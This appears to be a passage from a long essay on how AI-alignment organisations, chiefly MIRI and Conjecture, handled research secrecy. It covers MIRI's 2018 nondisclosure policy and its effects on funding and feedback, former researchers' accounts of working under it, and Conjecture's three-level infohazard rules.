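Soares listed five drawbacks and expected them to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, do less to speed up the work of people elsewhere, receive less scientific feedback, have more trouble raising money, and bear the social and practical burdens of keeping secrets. He planned to work hard on the recruiting problem, wasn't very worried about doing less to help researchers elsewhere, and thought MIRI would probably face the other three drawbacks in full. On balance, he still expected the policy to make research significantly faster.

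Recruiting seems to have gone well at first. MIRI relied on personal contact, including internships, a summer program and four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists. Its December 2019 appeal for donations said that its alignment research team had doubled in two years (MIRI, 2019). But about half of that period came before the announcement, and growth doesn't show whether MIRI found the people it most needed. A LessWrong reader suggested that the policy would also affect recruiting more slowly, because many of the people who would make breakthroughs were not yet researchers and normally prepared by reading MIRI's existing work. With less to read, they would arrive less prepared, or perhaps never discover that they were suited to the field.

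The loss to other researchers is harder to measure. In the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong post linking to the announcement, someone preparing a dissertation on limiting an AI's impact said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's private insights. They still understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial. Soares acknowledged that a few outsiders worked on similar problems and invited them to get in touch or join MIRI.

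Feedback may have been the most important loss. Another commenter described how NASA has had three independent teams write the same software, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. The commenter suggested that alignment research could also benefit from several teams, since one might notice a fatal flaw that another had missed. This requires someone to compare the teams' results. The donor who knew of the 2010 case saw a related problem in MIRI's published work on decision theory, which two academic philosophers had criticized in 2019. The donor thought their main objections were mistaken, but they did show that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood some of the academic work they criticized. The donor suspected that secrecy had worsened MIRI's isolation from academic philosophy.

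On the other hand, MIRI had received little useful feedback when it was more open. One of its defenders pointed out that most academics had ignored its research, and that the few outsiders who engaged with it tended to say they didn't see why it would work, without showing that it would fail. If that is right, MIRI lost less criticism by keeping its research private than one might expect. But one knowledgeable reader could make a large difference, at least to MIRI's finances, as had happened with logical induction.

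Secrecy mainly burdened the staff, some of whom later described publicly how it affected their work. Outsiders can see its effect on funding more easily because MIRI and its largest donor published the amounts.

### How donors coped

Before the policy, a donor could ask an expert to read MIRI's papers, as Open Philanthropy did. In 2016 it had given MIRI only $500,000, with strong reservations, partly because it found the technical quality of the research hard to judge. Then an outstanding machine-learning researcher wrote a very positive review of logical induction. Largely because of this review, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years. Most of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were still doubtful, but it now thought MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

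Open Philanthropy increased its funding of MIRI after the policy was adopted. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave $7,703,750, MIRI's largest grant to date. According to MIRI (2020), this grant and the remainder of an earlier one would pay for roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had been aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

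| Year | MIRI's public fundraiser | New general grant from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.5 million | $3,750,000 over three years |
| 2018 | $947,000 | None |
| 2019 | $601,120 | $2,652,500 over two years |
| 2020 | No formal fundraiser | $7,703,750 over two years |

The later grants apparently didn't depend on another expert review, since Open Philanthropy mentioned none when it announced them. It said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amounts. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) explains the procedure. Staff and trusted outside advisers read and discussed material that the organizations had submitted, then each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. It admitted that it was providing less oversight and vetting than it would have liked, and that individual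 donors sometimes assumed its investigations had been deeper than they were. A small donor who could not judge MIRI's secret research and took the large grants as proof of its quality was therefore relying on vetting that may not have happened.

The donor who had criticized MIRI's isolation published a long review of AI-safety organizations every December, comparing what each had produced with what it had spent. The 2018 review noted that MIRI had published only a few pieces that year, mostly blog posts. The reviewer didn't want to pressure researchers into revealing dangerous ideas to get funding, and thought MIRI's situation might well require secrecy. But an organization might also publish little because it had produced nothing worth publishing, because its staff enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets, or because it was hiding misconduct. A donor on the outside couldn't tell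 which reason applied.

The reviewer considered two remedies. Large donors could read the secret work and tell everyone else whether it deserved support, though the reviewer knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. Donors could also hope that employees would leak evidence of wrongdoing without leaking dangerous ideas. Neither remedy seemed dependable. The reviewer had given to MIRI for many years and admired its work, but decided not to donate that year, mainly because of the lack of disclosure and partly because of MIRI's large budget and reserves. The decision in the 2019 review was the same, for nearly the same reasons.

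Others disagreed. A researcher whose work MIRI funded argued that donors can judge an organization by its public output even if it also does private work, much as they can judge a charity without objecting to every dollar it spends on management. This is a fair reply to the idea that secrecy alone should disqualify an organization, but it helps MIRI only if its public output justifies the whole budget. MIRI's defender on LessWrong trusted it not to abuse the secrecy because it had been just as careful with logical induction, when it had a real result to protect. The defender also thought the secrecy was bad for public discussion and hoped MIRI would write up at least a few clear results.

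Smaller donors did give less, but it is unclear how much of this was due to the policy. The first fundraiser after the announcement raised well under half as much as the one before it. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) still called it a success and noted that cryptocurrency prices, which had helped in 2017, were much lower. The next fundraiser missed its $1 million goal by about $400,000. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) lists nondisclosure among eight possible causes and says that several donors had complained about the policy or about having too little information to compare MIRI with other charities. The other possible causes included changes in US tax law and chance. One to four large gifts usually had a strong effect on the total, and nobody gave more than $100,000 that year. MIRI did not know how much each cause had contributed.

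Soares's prediction about funding therefore held for individual donors but not for the total, because Open Philanthropy more than made up the difference. In 2020 it supplied roughly two-thirds of MIRI's funding, and MIRI didn't hold a fundraiser that winter.

### The failure of the 2017 program

In December 2019 MIRI described its progress on the new research as steady but said the concrete results had been disappointing. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. This was partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought human-level AI might arrive. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the program, and others moved to different experiments.

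Soares did not know why the research had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the underlying theory might have been wrong. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory.

Outsiders could not settle the question. They could not look for flaws in the theory without reading it, or judge the execution without the code and some record of what the team had tried. The best test of whether the problem was too hard would have been for another team to attempt it, but no other team had the ideas. MIRI published its spending and audited accounts every year, so people could see roughly how much the research had cost but not what it had produced.

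What to do with the unpublished material depends on why the project failed. If the theory was wrong, the ideas were probably not dangerous, and publishing them could have saved other researchers from repeating the mistake. If the theory was sound but MIRI carried it out badly, someone else might succeed with it, which would make the material more valuable and more dangerous. As long as MIRI couldn't tell which was true, its original argument for caution still applied, even to research it had abandoned. Jack Clark had hoped that other organizations would learn from the consequences of MIRI's decision, but they learned little beyond the fact that the project had failed.

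The evidence does not show that secrecy caused the failure. MIRI was trying to replace the foundations of modern AI, and most such attempts fail whether or not the details are published. Soares had called the project "blue sky" research from the beginning. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals that other groups had published, so in their view openness had not led those groups to a solution. No second team was doing the same research in public, so there were no results to compare with MIRI's.

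Soares had predicted that the policy's main benefit would be significantly faster research. The failure is some evidence against this, since two years later he was giving up on the project partly because it was too slow. The work might have gone even more slowly in public, but nothing MIRI has published shows the speedup he expected.

### From private research to public warnings

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main priorities, ahead of research. Its leaders had lost much of their hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and they had found politicians and the public more receptive than they expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time*, calling for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week. In 2018 Soares had written that MIRI was not trying to persuade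 anyone and had left outreach to others. Now it wanted as many people as possible to hear its arguments, and most of its work involved little secrecy. MIRI (2025) said its efforts that year centered on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

The old policy still affected how people saw the organization. In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked for a concrete list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over the past several years. The reader understood that MIRI had withheld most of its work for fear of information hazards. They thought this might be reasonable when asking large private donors for money, but was a poor way to raise it from the public. They suggested that for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI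 could at least disclose the hours spent, the general type of project, whether it was still running and any effects.

This was a sensible proposal. Disclosing the number of hours spent on a project would have helped donors judge whether MIRI was using its money well, and would have revealed almost nothing about how to build a dangerous AI. The general type of project could be more sensitive, since even a broad idea can be a hazard, but Soares had already disclosed that much about the 2017 program.

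Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that the reader was giving the fear of dangerous information a little too much weight. That fear was why MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research, he wrote, but not why it didn't publish complete lists of its outputs and budgets. MIRI published some of this information in some years. It didn't do more mainly because it wanted the freedom to try many unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one in advance or defend it afterward. He named the earlier research push as one that "didn't pan out". Donors who wanted to pay for a specific, measurable product should give MIRI less, he said, and MIRI did not feel entitled to anyone's money.

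Sabien's answer is consistent with the 2018 announcement, which also gave several reasons unrelated to danger. It is also candid, because it gives some donors a reason to leave. But it confirms a difficulty that the annual reviewer described seven years earlier. Once an organization has said that some of its work is too dangerous to publish, people tend to assume that danger explains everything they can't see. The organization may not intend this, and here an employee corrected someone who stated the assumption openly. Donors who assumed the same thing without asking would not have known they were wrong.

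The fundraiser raised about $1.8 million from roughly 350 donors, plus $1.6 million in matching funds. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) called it the strongest in the organization's history, although it reached only 57% of its goal. Because donors were now paying mostly for public communication, the result is weak evidence of whether they would have supported another secret research program. The reader's guess that large private donors would be easier to convince turned out to be right. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also funds Open Philanthropy, gave $10 million, more than five times the fundraiser's total before matching.

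## What MIRI researchers said about working under secrecy

Two former MIRI researchers have described at length what it was like to work under secrecy. Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 until June 2017, wrote in 2021 about her experience and objected mainly to rules that kept colleagues from talking to one another. Thomas Kwa, who worked there from September 2022 to September 2023, gave his account as he left, in Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon's *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a LessWrong dialogue that several of his teammates joined. His main difficulty was that his mentor, Nate Soares, would not tell the team most of what he thought.

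Neither Taylor nor Kwa was at MIRI when the secret research was at its height. Taylor left more than a year before MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) made privacy the official default, and Kwa arrived almost two years after Soares wrote that the 2017 program had largely failed.

### Taylor's account

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Taylor traced the shift to secrecy to early 2017, when MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops on reasoning and shared much of MIRI's social circle.) Many of her colleagues had secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She recalled that MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that they had a secret project. Researchers were supposed to discuss their work with an executive instead,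 who could connect people with similar projects.

The rule has some logic, because if people could ask and only those with secret projects refused to answer, each refusal would give the secret away. But it burdens everyone, including people with nothing to hide, and protects very little. Taylor pointed out that it concealed only who was working on a secret project, and knowing that is not nearly enough to work out an insight about AI. She thought MIRI should have let people say that they had a secret project without saying which one. This seems right unless the existence of such projects was itself sensitive, and by the end of 2018 MIRI had publicly announced that it had them.

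Taylor suspected that the rule's real purpose was to control people by isolating them. Soares remembered it coming out of practical questions that arose when several researchers wanted to do closed research. A project's leader could keep its results and direction private, but the researchers debated whether the same applied to the list of people working on it, and whether one project naming its members would undermine another that wanted to keep its own list secret. Soares recalled telling a group of researchers who kept returning to these questions to come to him if they were having trouble, so that they could get back to work. Taylor recalled hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above, and complaining about it. She acknowledged that MIRI might have changed it afterward and that not everyone remembered it.

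Both of them could be right, since an executive who says "come to me" can easily sound as if he is telling people not to go to each other. Recollections published four years later can't settle what anyone said in a meeting, but they are better evidence of what an employee believed the rules were, and that belief determined whether she asked her colleagues anything.

Soares wrote that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood in several places. He said they had regularly miscommunicated before she left. He was reluctant to reply because a former employer who answers criticism in public may discourage others from speaking. After Taylor published a second post, Soares appears to have written a blunter comment, calling many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, a LessWrong post about a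 new way to rate comments, reproduces the comment.

Secrecy can make such misunderstandings more likely, as one of the disputed conversations suggests. In the second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor wrote that Soares had told her the pieces needed to build human-level AI were probably already out there. She said he would not explain how to assemble them, because that would be dangerous, but encouraged her to work it out herself. As Soares remembered it, they were arguing about forecasts when Taylor said human-level AI would not arrive in their lifetimes, and he replied in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing insights were already in the published literature. Taylor later edited her post to note that he had not meant this was likely. In most workplaces his remark would have been an ordinary debating point, but Taylor worked with people who had secret projects,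 so she could reasonably have taken it as a hint.

She also met resistance when she wanted to write a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive. The objection was that a real conversation about this among rationalists, the community around LessWrong, would make AI come sooner. Taylor later published forecasts similar to the ones she had planned and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous they were. Researchers and heads of AI companies now routinely publish such forecasts. A post in 2017 could still have done harm, since a striking prediction might attract money and talent to the field. But Taylor thought human-level AI was further off than MIRI's leaders did, and a post arguing that progress would be slow seems unlikely to have sped it up.

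MIRI also kept private some mathematics about extortion and binding commitments, the ideas behind Roko's basilisk. Taylor said MIRI mostly did not specify its reasons.

Taylor's most important argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory, is that employees and donors couldn't judge whether MIRI needed its secrecy, because they couldn't see the hidden information to tell how dangerous it was. She noted that secret knowledge can sometimes be tested without being revealed. In the 15th and 16th centuries, mathematicians proved that they had valuable secret methods by using them to win public contests. She complained that MIRI's leaders had not used their supposed knowledge to win bets or persuade people who disagreed with them. This test is harder for MIRI than it was for the mathematicians. MIRI might not be able to win any contests with an unfinished theory, and a demonstration good enough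 to convince skeptics may show AI developers what is possible. Even so, MIRI could have shown the material to a few trusted outside readers.

Taylor had a severe mental health crisis in the fall of 2017, a few months after leaving. She believes MIRI's secrecy was one of many contributing factors. Others dispute the causes, and public posts cannot settle the question. Less controversially, being unable to talk about a serious worry is stressful. Some commenters suggested that MIRI give its staff access to independent counselors. Another pointed out that this is difficult for an organization that wants to protect its secrets from intelligence agencies, because the counselor's office would have to be secure too.

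### Comparisons with classified work and Leverage

Several readers were surprised that MIRI would keep secrets from its own researchers. One argued that people at MIRI should understand better than most why dangerous ideas must not spread, and so should be free to talk to each other without permission. This reader thought such freedom would help them think as productively as possible.

Others replied that such rules are normal in government and military work. Employees with security clearances can't discuss a classified project even with a member of their own small group unless that person needs to know, and they can't acknowledge the existence of some projects. One commenter explained that organizations limit how much any one person can reveal because even trustworthy people occasionally slip up, not to separate trustworthy people from untrustworthy ones. Another suggested that MIRI needed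 its rules in advance, because by the time researchers recognize a dangerous secret, it may be too late to start protecting it.

The rule Taylor described was therefore less strange than it sounds, but it may still have been a poor fit for MIRI. Agencies that handle classified information have detailed written guidelines and staff to interpret them, whereas MIRI's researchers seem to have been working out the rules as they went. The classified system also has serious faults. A commenter who had worked in it said employees had an incentive to hide financial or mental health problems, because they could lose their clearance by reporting them.

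Need-to-know rules are also easier to apply when managers can divide the work into separate pieces. Bird Concept, one of Kwa's interviewers, compared MIRI's problem with a scene in the film *Oppenheimer*. General Leslie Groves wants to keep the Manhattan Project's teams apart, but the scientists hold joint seminars because they can't think clearly about the bomb without seeing the whole problem. Groves reluctantly agrees and limits who can attend. Bird Concept had heard past MIRI employees complain that it was hard to build something without knowing what it was for, and Kwa had heard the same. These secondhand accounts probably refer to the engineers of the 2017 program, whose experience neither Taylor nor Kwa could describe directly.

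A research associate who was funded by MIRI but had no access to its secrets said the internal rule was the most worrying part of Taylor's account. The associate hadn't known about the rule and thought MIRI's supporters should have. They suggested that MIRI could have been more open about its management and general plans while still protecting its technical ideas.

Taylor wrote her first post partly to compare MIRI with Leverage Research, another Bay Area organization, after a former member of Leverage described her experiences there. One commenter, who had just spent several days talking to people about Leverage, thought its secrecy and fear of leaks were drastically greater than anywhere else in the community. The commenter had never heard of anyone at MIRI becoming as isolated as some people at Leverage had, but believed MIRI's leaders had underestimated the downsides of secrecy. The commenter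 cared most about whether people could get an outside perspective when they needed one. Taylor's own view of MIRI was mixed, but she didn't regret choosing it over Google or academia. In the comments, she said that as far as she could tell, it was the most high-integrity organization doing AI safety research.

### Kwa's information bubble

Kwa joined a team with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett that later grew to six people. Soares mentored them loosely, meeting them for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. They first studied the "sharp left turn", Soares's term for the possibility that an AI's capabilities will suddenly extend to new situations while its alignment does not. They then studied idealized models of how a mind pursues goals. Kwa worked full time until March 2023 and quarter time after that.

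The whole project had one "info bubble". As Kwa understood it, Soares's ideas could leave the bubble only with his approval, while team members could share their own ideas as they saw fit. Most of Soares's detailed thinking never entered the bubble. He considered it too close to capabilities insights and believed the team could do good work without it if they were good at research. After a year on a project that started with the sharp left turn, Kwa still hadn't heard some of Soares's reasons for expecting it.

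Bird Concept asked how the team could tell the two kinds of ideas apart. For example, if Soares offered an abstract way of looking at a problem and a researcher used it to discover something about how agents behave, the discovery would belong partly to each of them. Kwa agreed that this had been a serious problem. The project was meant to absorb Soares's way of thinking, and the feared harm would come from that way of thinking reaching the leading AI laboratories. Before sharing an idea, the team needed a long conversation about which earlier ideas it came from and how much it revealed about them. This discouraged the team from sharing anything.

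Suppose that 20% of a group's ideas are protected and that each new idea draws on five existing ones, chosen at random. The chance that a new idea has no protected ancestor is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If the next round of ideas each draw on five of these new ones, fewer than 1% will have no protected ancestor (0.33^5 ≈ 0.004). Real ideas don't combine this evenly, but a group that protects every descendant of a secret may soon have almost nothing it can publish.

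A better test is whether a reader could reconstruct the protected idea from the new one. Many ideas derived from protected ones would pass, because they reveal almost nothing about their origins. However, only someone who understands the protected idea can apply this test. On Kwa's team that person was usually Soares, whom the team saw one week in six. If the secret is a general way of thinking, even he might struggle to say what a reader could reconstruct.

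Soares later said the team had misunderstood the agreement. He said he had arranged it with Hebbar, and the others were supposed to follow Hebbar's judgment, not his, about what to keep confidential. He had tried to explain this to the whole team but had perhaps not succeeded. Kwa then clarified that Soares had insisted on approving what they shared in only a couple of cases, although in practice the team preferred to ask him.

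Soares also described looser rules than Taylor did. He had an interest in remembering them that way, but Kwa's correction partly supports him. A commenter on Taylor's post had suggested that one reason researchers might say less than the rules allowed is that staying quiet is easier than keeping track of exactly what they may say. A researcher who says too much might also cause a catastrophe, or at least be blamed for one, while hardly anyone will notice if they say too little.

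Near the end of the project, the team discussed its work with someone Kwa called Buck, evidently Buck Shlegeris, who was a MIRI researcher himself in 2019 (*I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*). Buck pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to be left. Kwa had also hoped that Soares understood dangers that everyone else was neglecting, but the Alignment Research Center, another research group, was already thinking about them.

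The secrecy rules probably don't explain the whole delay. The team was free to share its own ideas, and a former MIRI researcher should have been easier to consult than most outsiders. Kwa had also gone part time in March because the project was not producing enough concrete problems to work on. But he cited the conversation as an example of why the team should have shared more, and he learned things from it that he had apparently not found in a year inside the bubble.

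### The expected value of withholding

The team was cautious because Soares and Yudkowsky might have a way of thinking that was useful for both alignment and capabilities. If the team discussed its work with other alignment researchers, this way of thinking might spread among them and eventually reach OpenAI, where it would speed up AI development. When a reader called this an extraordinary thing to believe, Kwa replied with estimates, all of which he described as very rough. Multiplying the two probabilities in each row gives the chance that sharing would help capabilities.

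| Kwa's estimates | Mindset is useful | It spreads if useful | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier view, team is careful | 45% | 15% | About 7% |
| Earlier view, team talks to many people | 45% | 50% | 22.5% |
| View in 2023, team is careful | 15% | 15% | About 2% |
| View in 2023, team talks to many people | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |

Whether these risks are acceptable depends on what the project might achieve. Let p be its chance of a major success and V the value of that success. Let c be the chance that sharing ideas greatly helps capabilities, and H the harm this would do. If the team shares its ideas, the expected value of the project is

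pV − cH.

Kwa said the team had worried about a scenario in which their inexperience made success unlikely, while the chance of harm was 15% whether or not they succeeded. If the chance of success is 1%, the benefit of success must be more than 15 times the harm for the project to be worthwhile (0.15/0.01 = 15). Keeping the ideas private removes most of the expected harm. It may also reduce the chance of success, but that chance is only 1% to begin with. Soares used similar reasoning when he decided not to tell the team most of what he thought. He saw some benefit in telling them but considered their chance of success too low to justify the risk.

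This argument depends on c staying the same however unlikely the team is to succeed. Suppose instead that the team's ideas can help capabilities only if they work. Then c equals p multiplied by r, the chance that a successful idea spreads and does harm. The expected value becomes

p(V − rH).

Now a small p makes both the benefit and the harm less likely, so it can't turn a worthwhile project into a harmful one. A team that will probably fail has no special reason for secrecy.

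Kwa moved toward this view. Because the team was stuck, he thought its ideas were probably not very dangerous and outside advice would have been worth more. He still thought a useful way of thinking could spread easily, but he had come to doubt that the team's way of thinking would be useful for capabilities, lowering his estimate of the probability from 45% to 15%. He also thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, so the team could have worked openly until it had impressive results and then gone private.

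That last proposal is sensible for specific results, but it works less well if the hazard is a general way of thinking, since the team would have revealed it before any results arrived. The team's failure is also limited evidence that its ideas were harmless. An idea could make AI more powerful without solving any part of alignment, which is what Soares feared. He said there was some chance he had ideas that could speed up AI if he tried to develop them. He said this was different from being confident that any particular idea would work, because most ideas don't.

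The evidence that MIRI's way of thinking was dangerous was weak too. Kwa cited logical induction as a reason to take the possibility seriously, but two years after MIRI published it, machine-learning researchers were not using it. He also admitted that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such questions, and that difference can determine whether a team should share its work. If sharing would raise the chance of success by three percentage points, and the benefit and harm were equally large, the team should share at a 1% risk and keep quiet at a 10% risk.

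### What Kwa's teammates thought

The rest of the team worked under the same restrictions, and not all of them objected. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found the security requirements basically reasonable and had learned more in those months than at any other time in life. Gillen agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, but thought poor communication with Soares had made the work take about twice as long. Hebbar was still somewhat excited about a direction he had found with Soares's help. Barnett's view was between Kwa's and Gillen's. He was disappointed by the results and thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising.

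Soares said he had been so hard to reach because, when Hebbar asked him to mentor the group, he was happy to provide money but reluctant to give it much of his own attention. They settled on occasional meetings, which he called a "sad/grudging" attempt. The long gaps between meetings were mostly due to his limited time, not to security, but this doesn't explain why he kept so much from the team when they did meet.

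Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience and Soares's unusual research methods. Disagreeing with Soares was uncomfortable because he became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood. Kwa guessed that he could be persuaded on about a third of the points where they differed, but he was afraid to raise them all. More openness with outsiders would have given the team more criticism, but it might not have made these conversations easier.

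No similar team worked without the restrictions, so nobody can say how much each of these causes mattered. Kwa thought full access to Soares's ideas would probably have helped, but he wasn't sure. He was also judging the rules after the project had failed, when it was easy to think the team had been too careful, and they might have looked wise if the project had produced something powerful.

Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn from such accounts. Kwa was deliberately vague in parts of the dialogue because he didn't know how much Soares would want him to share. Raemon, the other interviewer, had heard similar things about MIRI before, but only in confidential conversations. Taylor and Kwa may be unusually critical, or just unusually willing to write in public.

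### A researcher who kept his work public

MIRI made exceptions to its policy. Evan Hubinger joined as a researcher after an internship at OpenAI, and he and MIRI agreed that his work would remain public by default. He thought making AI safe would take an entire field working together, so researchers had to share their findings. He still planned to review his results for possible harm before publishing them.

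A commenter on Hubinger's announcement replied that the policy was meant to help researchers, not to make them "jump through hoops". If everyone on a project thought it should obviously be public, they could publish without bureaucracy. Private-by-default research was for people who felt uneasy about publishing and did not want to decide too early. The commenter added that machine-learning researchers face strong social pressure to publish, so they may be too quick to assume their work is safe.

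Hubinger arrived with his own research program and settled the terms before he started, whereas the work of Kwa's team depended on ideas that belonged to someone else. A private-by-default rule can take pressure off the person who had an idea, but colleagues who want to build on it may need permission before they can discuss their own work. Another commenter, who worked at LessWrong's offices, was pleased that Hubinger would keep writing publicly. They had advised a friend looking for a job in alignment not to accept secrets lightly, because people who are afraid of revealing one by accident may find it too much effort to talk to outsiders at all.

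## Conjecture's written rules for secret, private and public projects

On Kwa's team at MIRI, nobody seems to have written down the terms of the "info bubble", and Soares and the team understood them differently. Conjecture, an alignment company in London, published written rules on 29 July 2022. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* set out who could know about a project, who could bring in someone new and who had to agree before the results became public. Yudkowsky, Hubinger and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center were among the outsiders who gave feedback on it. Conjecture wanted people to be able to hold it to its rules ("shame on us if we break this principle"). It also hoped that other organizations would adopt similar ones, since two groups can talk more freely if each knows how the other handles secrets.

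### The founders' experience at EleutherAI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture in March 2022 with five employees. Leahy and Black had helped found EleutherAI, an online community that formed on the chat service Discord in July 2020 to build an open version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. EleutherAI had channels that anyone could read, and it gave its models away.

When Conjecture launched, Leahy said that EleutherAI had never had a rule of releasing everything. It would not have released a model of unprecedented size, for example. He thought its members had done an "astoundingly good job" of not publicizing every interesting discovery, but there were obvious limits to how much such an open community could keep private. He expected to face the problem again at Conjecture. AI systems are less useful when they don't reliably do what people want, so progress on alignment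 may also make them more powerful.

In its founding announcement, Conjecture (2022) called its approach "non-disclosure-by-default", almost the same phrase Soares had used four years earlier. It would review everything internally before sharing it. Unlike MIRI, Conjecture was a for-profit company with venture capital and planned to sell products. Its founders kept complete control.

Leahy said the aim was to make disclosure deliberate, not as difficult as possible. Researchers would have time to think and could still publish afterward.

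### What the policy covered

The policy applied to employees, interns and collaborators, and covered only information that could advance AI capabilities. It explicitly excluded risks to Conjecture's reputation. This exclusion was useful because a company could otherwise hide its failures by labeling embarrassing facts as hazards.

Conjecture gave five examples of hazards. Three were leaking code, a technique or a theory that makes it possible to train neural networks faster. The other two involved techniques that were already published. Employees were not to reveal that Conjecture had used such a technique to speed up training, or even that it was interested in doing so. These are attention hazards in Bostrom's sense, because others can infer from a capable research group's interest that a technique is worth trying.

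The last two examples partly undo the exclusion of reputational risks. Conjecture had said it would study state-of-the-art models without pushing the frontier of capabilities. An employee who thought the company was breaking this promise would struggle to say so publicly without revealing which techniques it was using. That information would be both dangerous and embarrassing, and the policy would require the employee to keep it secret.

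Apart from these examples, the policy didn't explain how to recognize a hazard. One reader called it a process document and said the real policy, on which ideas to treat as hazardous and why, was apparently up to the project leads and the coordinator who oversaw the system. Under the advice attached to the rules, employees could discuss an idea normally if it helped alignment and had only a very small chance of improving capabilities, but should treat it as risky if they had any doubt. The advice didn't specify how small the chance had to be. MIRI hadn't found a reliable test either, so relying partly on judgment was probably unavoidable.

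### The three levels

Conjecture classified every project as secret, private or public.

| Level | Who may know | How to tell someone new | How to make it more widely available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Consult the project lead and let members object; the coordinator has the final word | To private: every member and the coordinator must agree |
| Private | Listed groups, such as another safety organization | Check that the person's group is on the list, explain the restrictions and notify colleagues | To public: every member must agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve |
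| Public | Anyone | Use discretion | Already public, and permanently so |

Each secret or private project had an access document that listed who knew about it. Everything related to a secret project was secret too, unless the people who knew the secret agreed in writing to "whitelist" a particular piece of information, which they could then share under the rules for private projects. This let researchers separate harmless ideas from the dangerous ones they came from, which Kwa's team had struggled to do. But they had to ask for each exception, so a harmless idea stayed secret if nobody thought to list it.

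Conjecture restricted whole projects and code repositories where it could, because people find it easier to keep track of one secret than a hundred. It accepted that this would restrict more information than necessary. It also discouraged the private level, which depended on groups with fuzzy boundaries, and preferred to make things either secret or public.

Inside the company, employees could share details of a secret project only with colleagues who needed to know them. They could tell other colleagues that they were working on a secret project but nothing more, which is the arrangement Taylor had wanted at MIRI. If someone asked directly, they were supposed to admit that they were following an infohazard policy and explain why. The accompanying advice was more evasive, namely that it was usually easiest and safest to talk about other work and avoid implying that a hazard existed.

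### One finding from idea to publication

To see how the rules fit together, suppose Maya, a researcher, is working on a public project about how language models store facts. She notices that one of her measurements identifies training examples a network could skip, which would let it learn just as much in 30% less time.

1. Maya speaks to her project lead or to the coordinator, preferably in person, because the policy discourages writing about secrets. Her method could conceivably advance capabilities, so it should start as a secret project. She can also request this herself, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse.
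2. The coordinator and the project lead discuss what the secret covers, where traces of it already exist, who knows and who needs to know. They list five people, including themselves and Maya, and move her notes and code to a restricted folder.
3. Maya still needs the measurement for her original project. The five agree in writing to whitelist it, but not its use in training. She can now explain the measurement to the groups they have listed, but she can't post it online.
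4. At a social event, a researcher from another organization describes a similar idea. Maya may ask how far the person has got, but she can't mention her own work, even if they may never meet again. If she wants the person's help, she has to propose adding them to the list and wait.
5. Tests suggest that the method works only on small networks and is probably harmless. To share it with another safety organization, all five must agree to make the project private.
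6. Maya then asks to publish. Everyone on the project must agree again, and a strong majority of the trusted outsiders must approve.

The outside vote was the policy's most unusual feature. Yudkowsky had deleted Roko's post on his own authority, and MIRI had never said who would approve its releases. When Conjecture published the policy, it was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and the alignment researcher John Wentworth as reviewers, but none of them had confirmed.

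Such a panel could catch a mistake that everyone on the project had made, and so reduce the unilateralist's curse. But it could not correct excessive caution. The outsiders would vote after every insider had agreed to publish, so they would never see a harmless finding that one insider wrongly considered dangerous. All four candidates also belonged to the same research community as Conjecture and might share its blind spots.

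Requiring everyone to agree also makes a wrongful veto more likely as a project grows. If each member has an independent 10% chance of error, the chance of a wrongful veto rises from 41% with five members to 79% with fifteen. A reader noticed this problem and suggested a rule that would become less strict, relative to size, in larger groups. Conjecture's rule gave someone who hoped to publish a reason to keep the list short, which would also leave fewer people to notice errors in the work.

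Making a project secret was much easier. One person could ask, and the default was to say yes. Some of this imbalance is justified, since publication is irreversible, but waiting also has drawbacks. Conjecture acknowledged this in the policy, writing that asking many people about one's work "helps a lot" and that 99% of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, valuable only because people share them.

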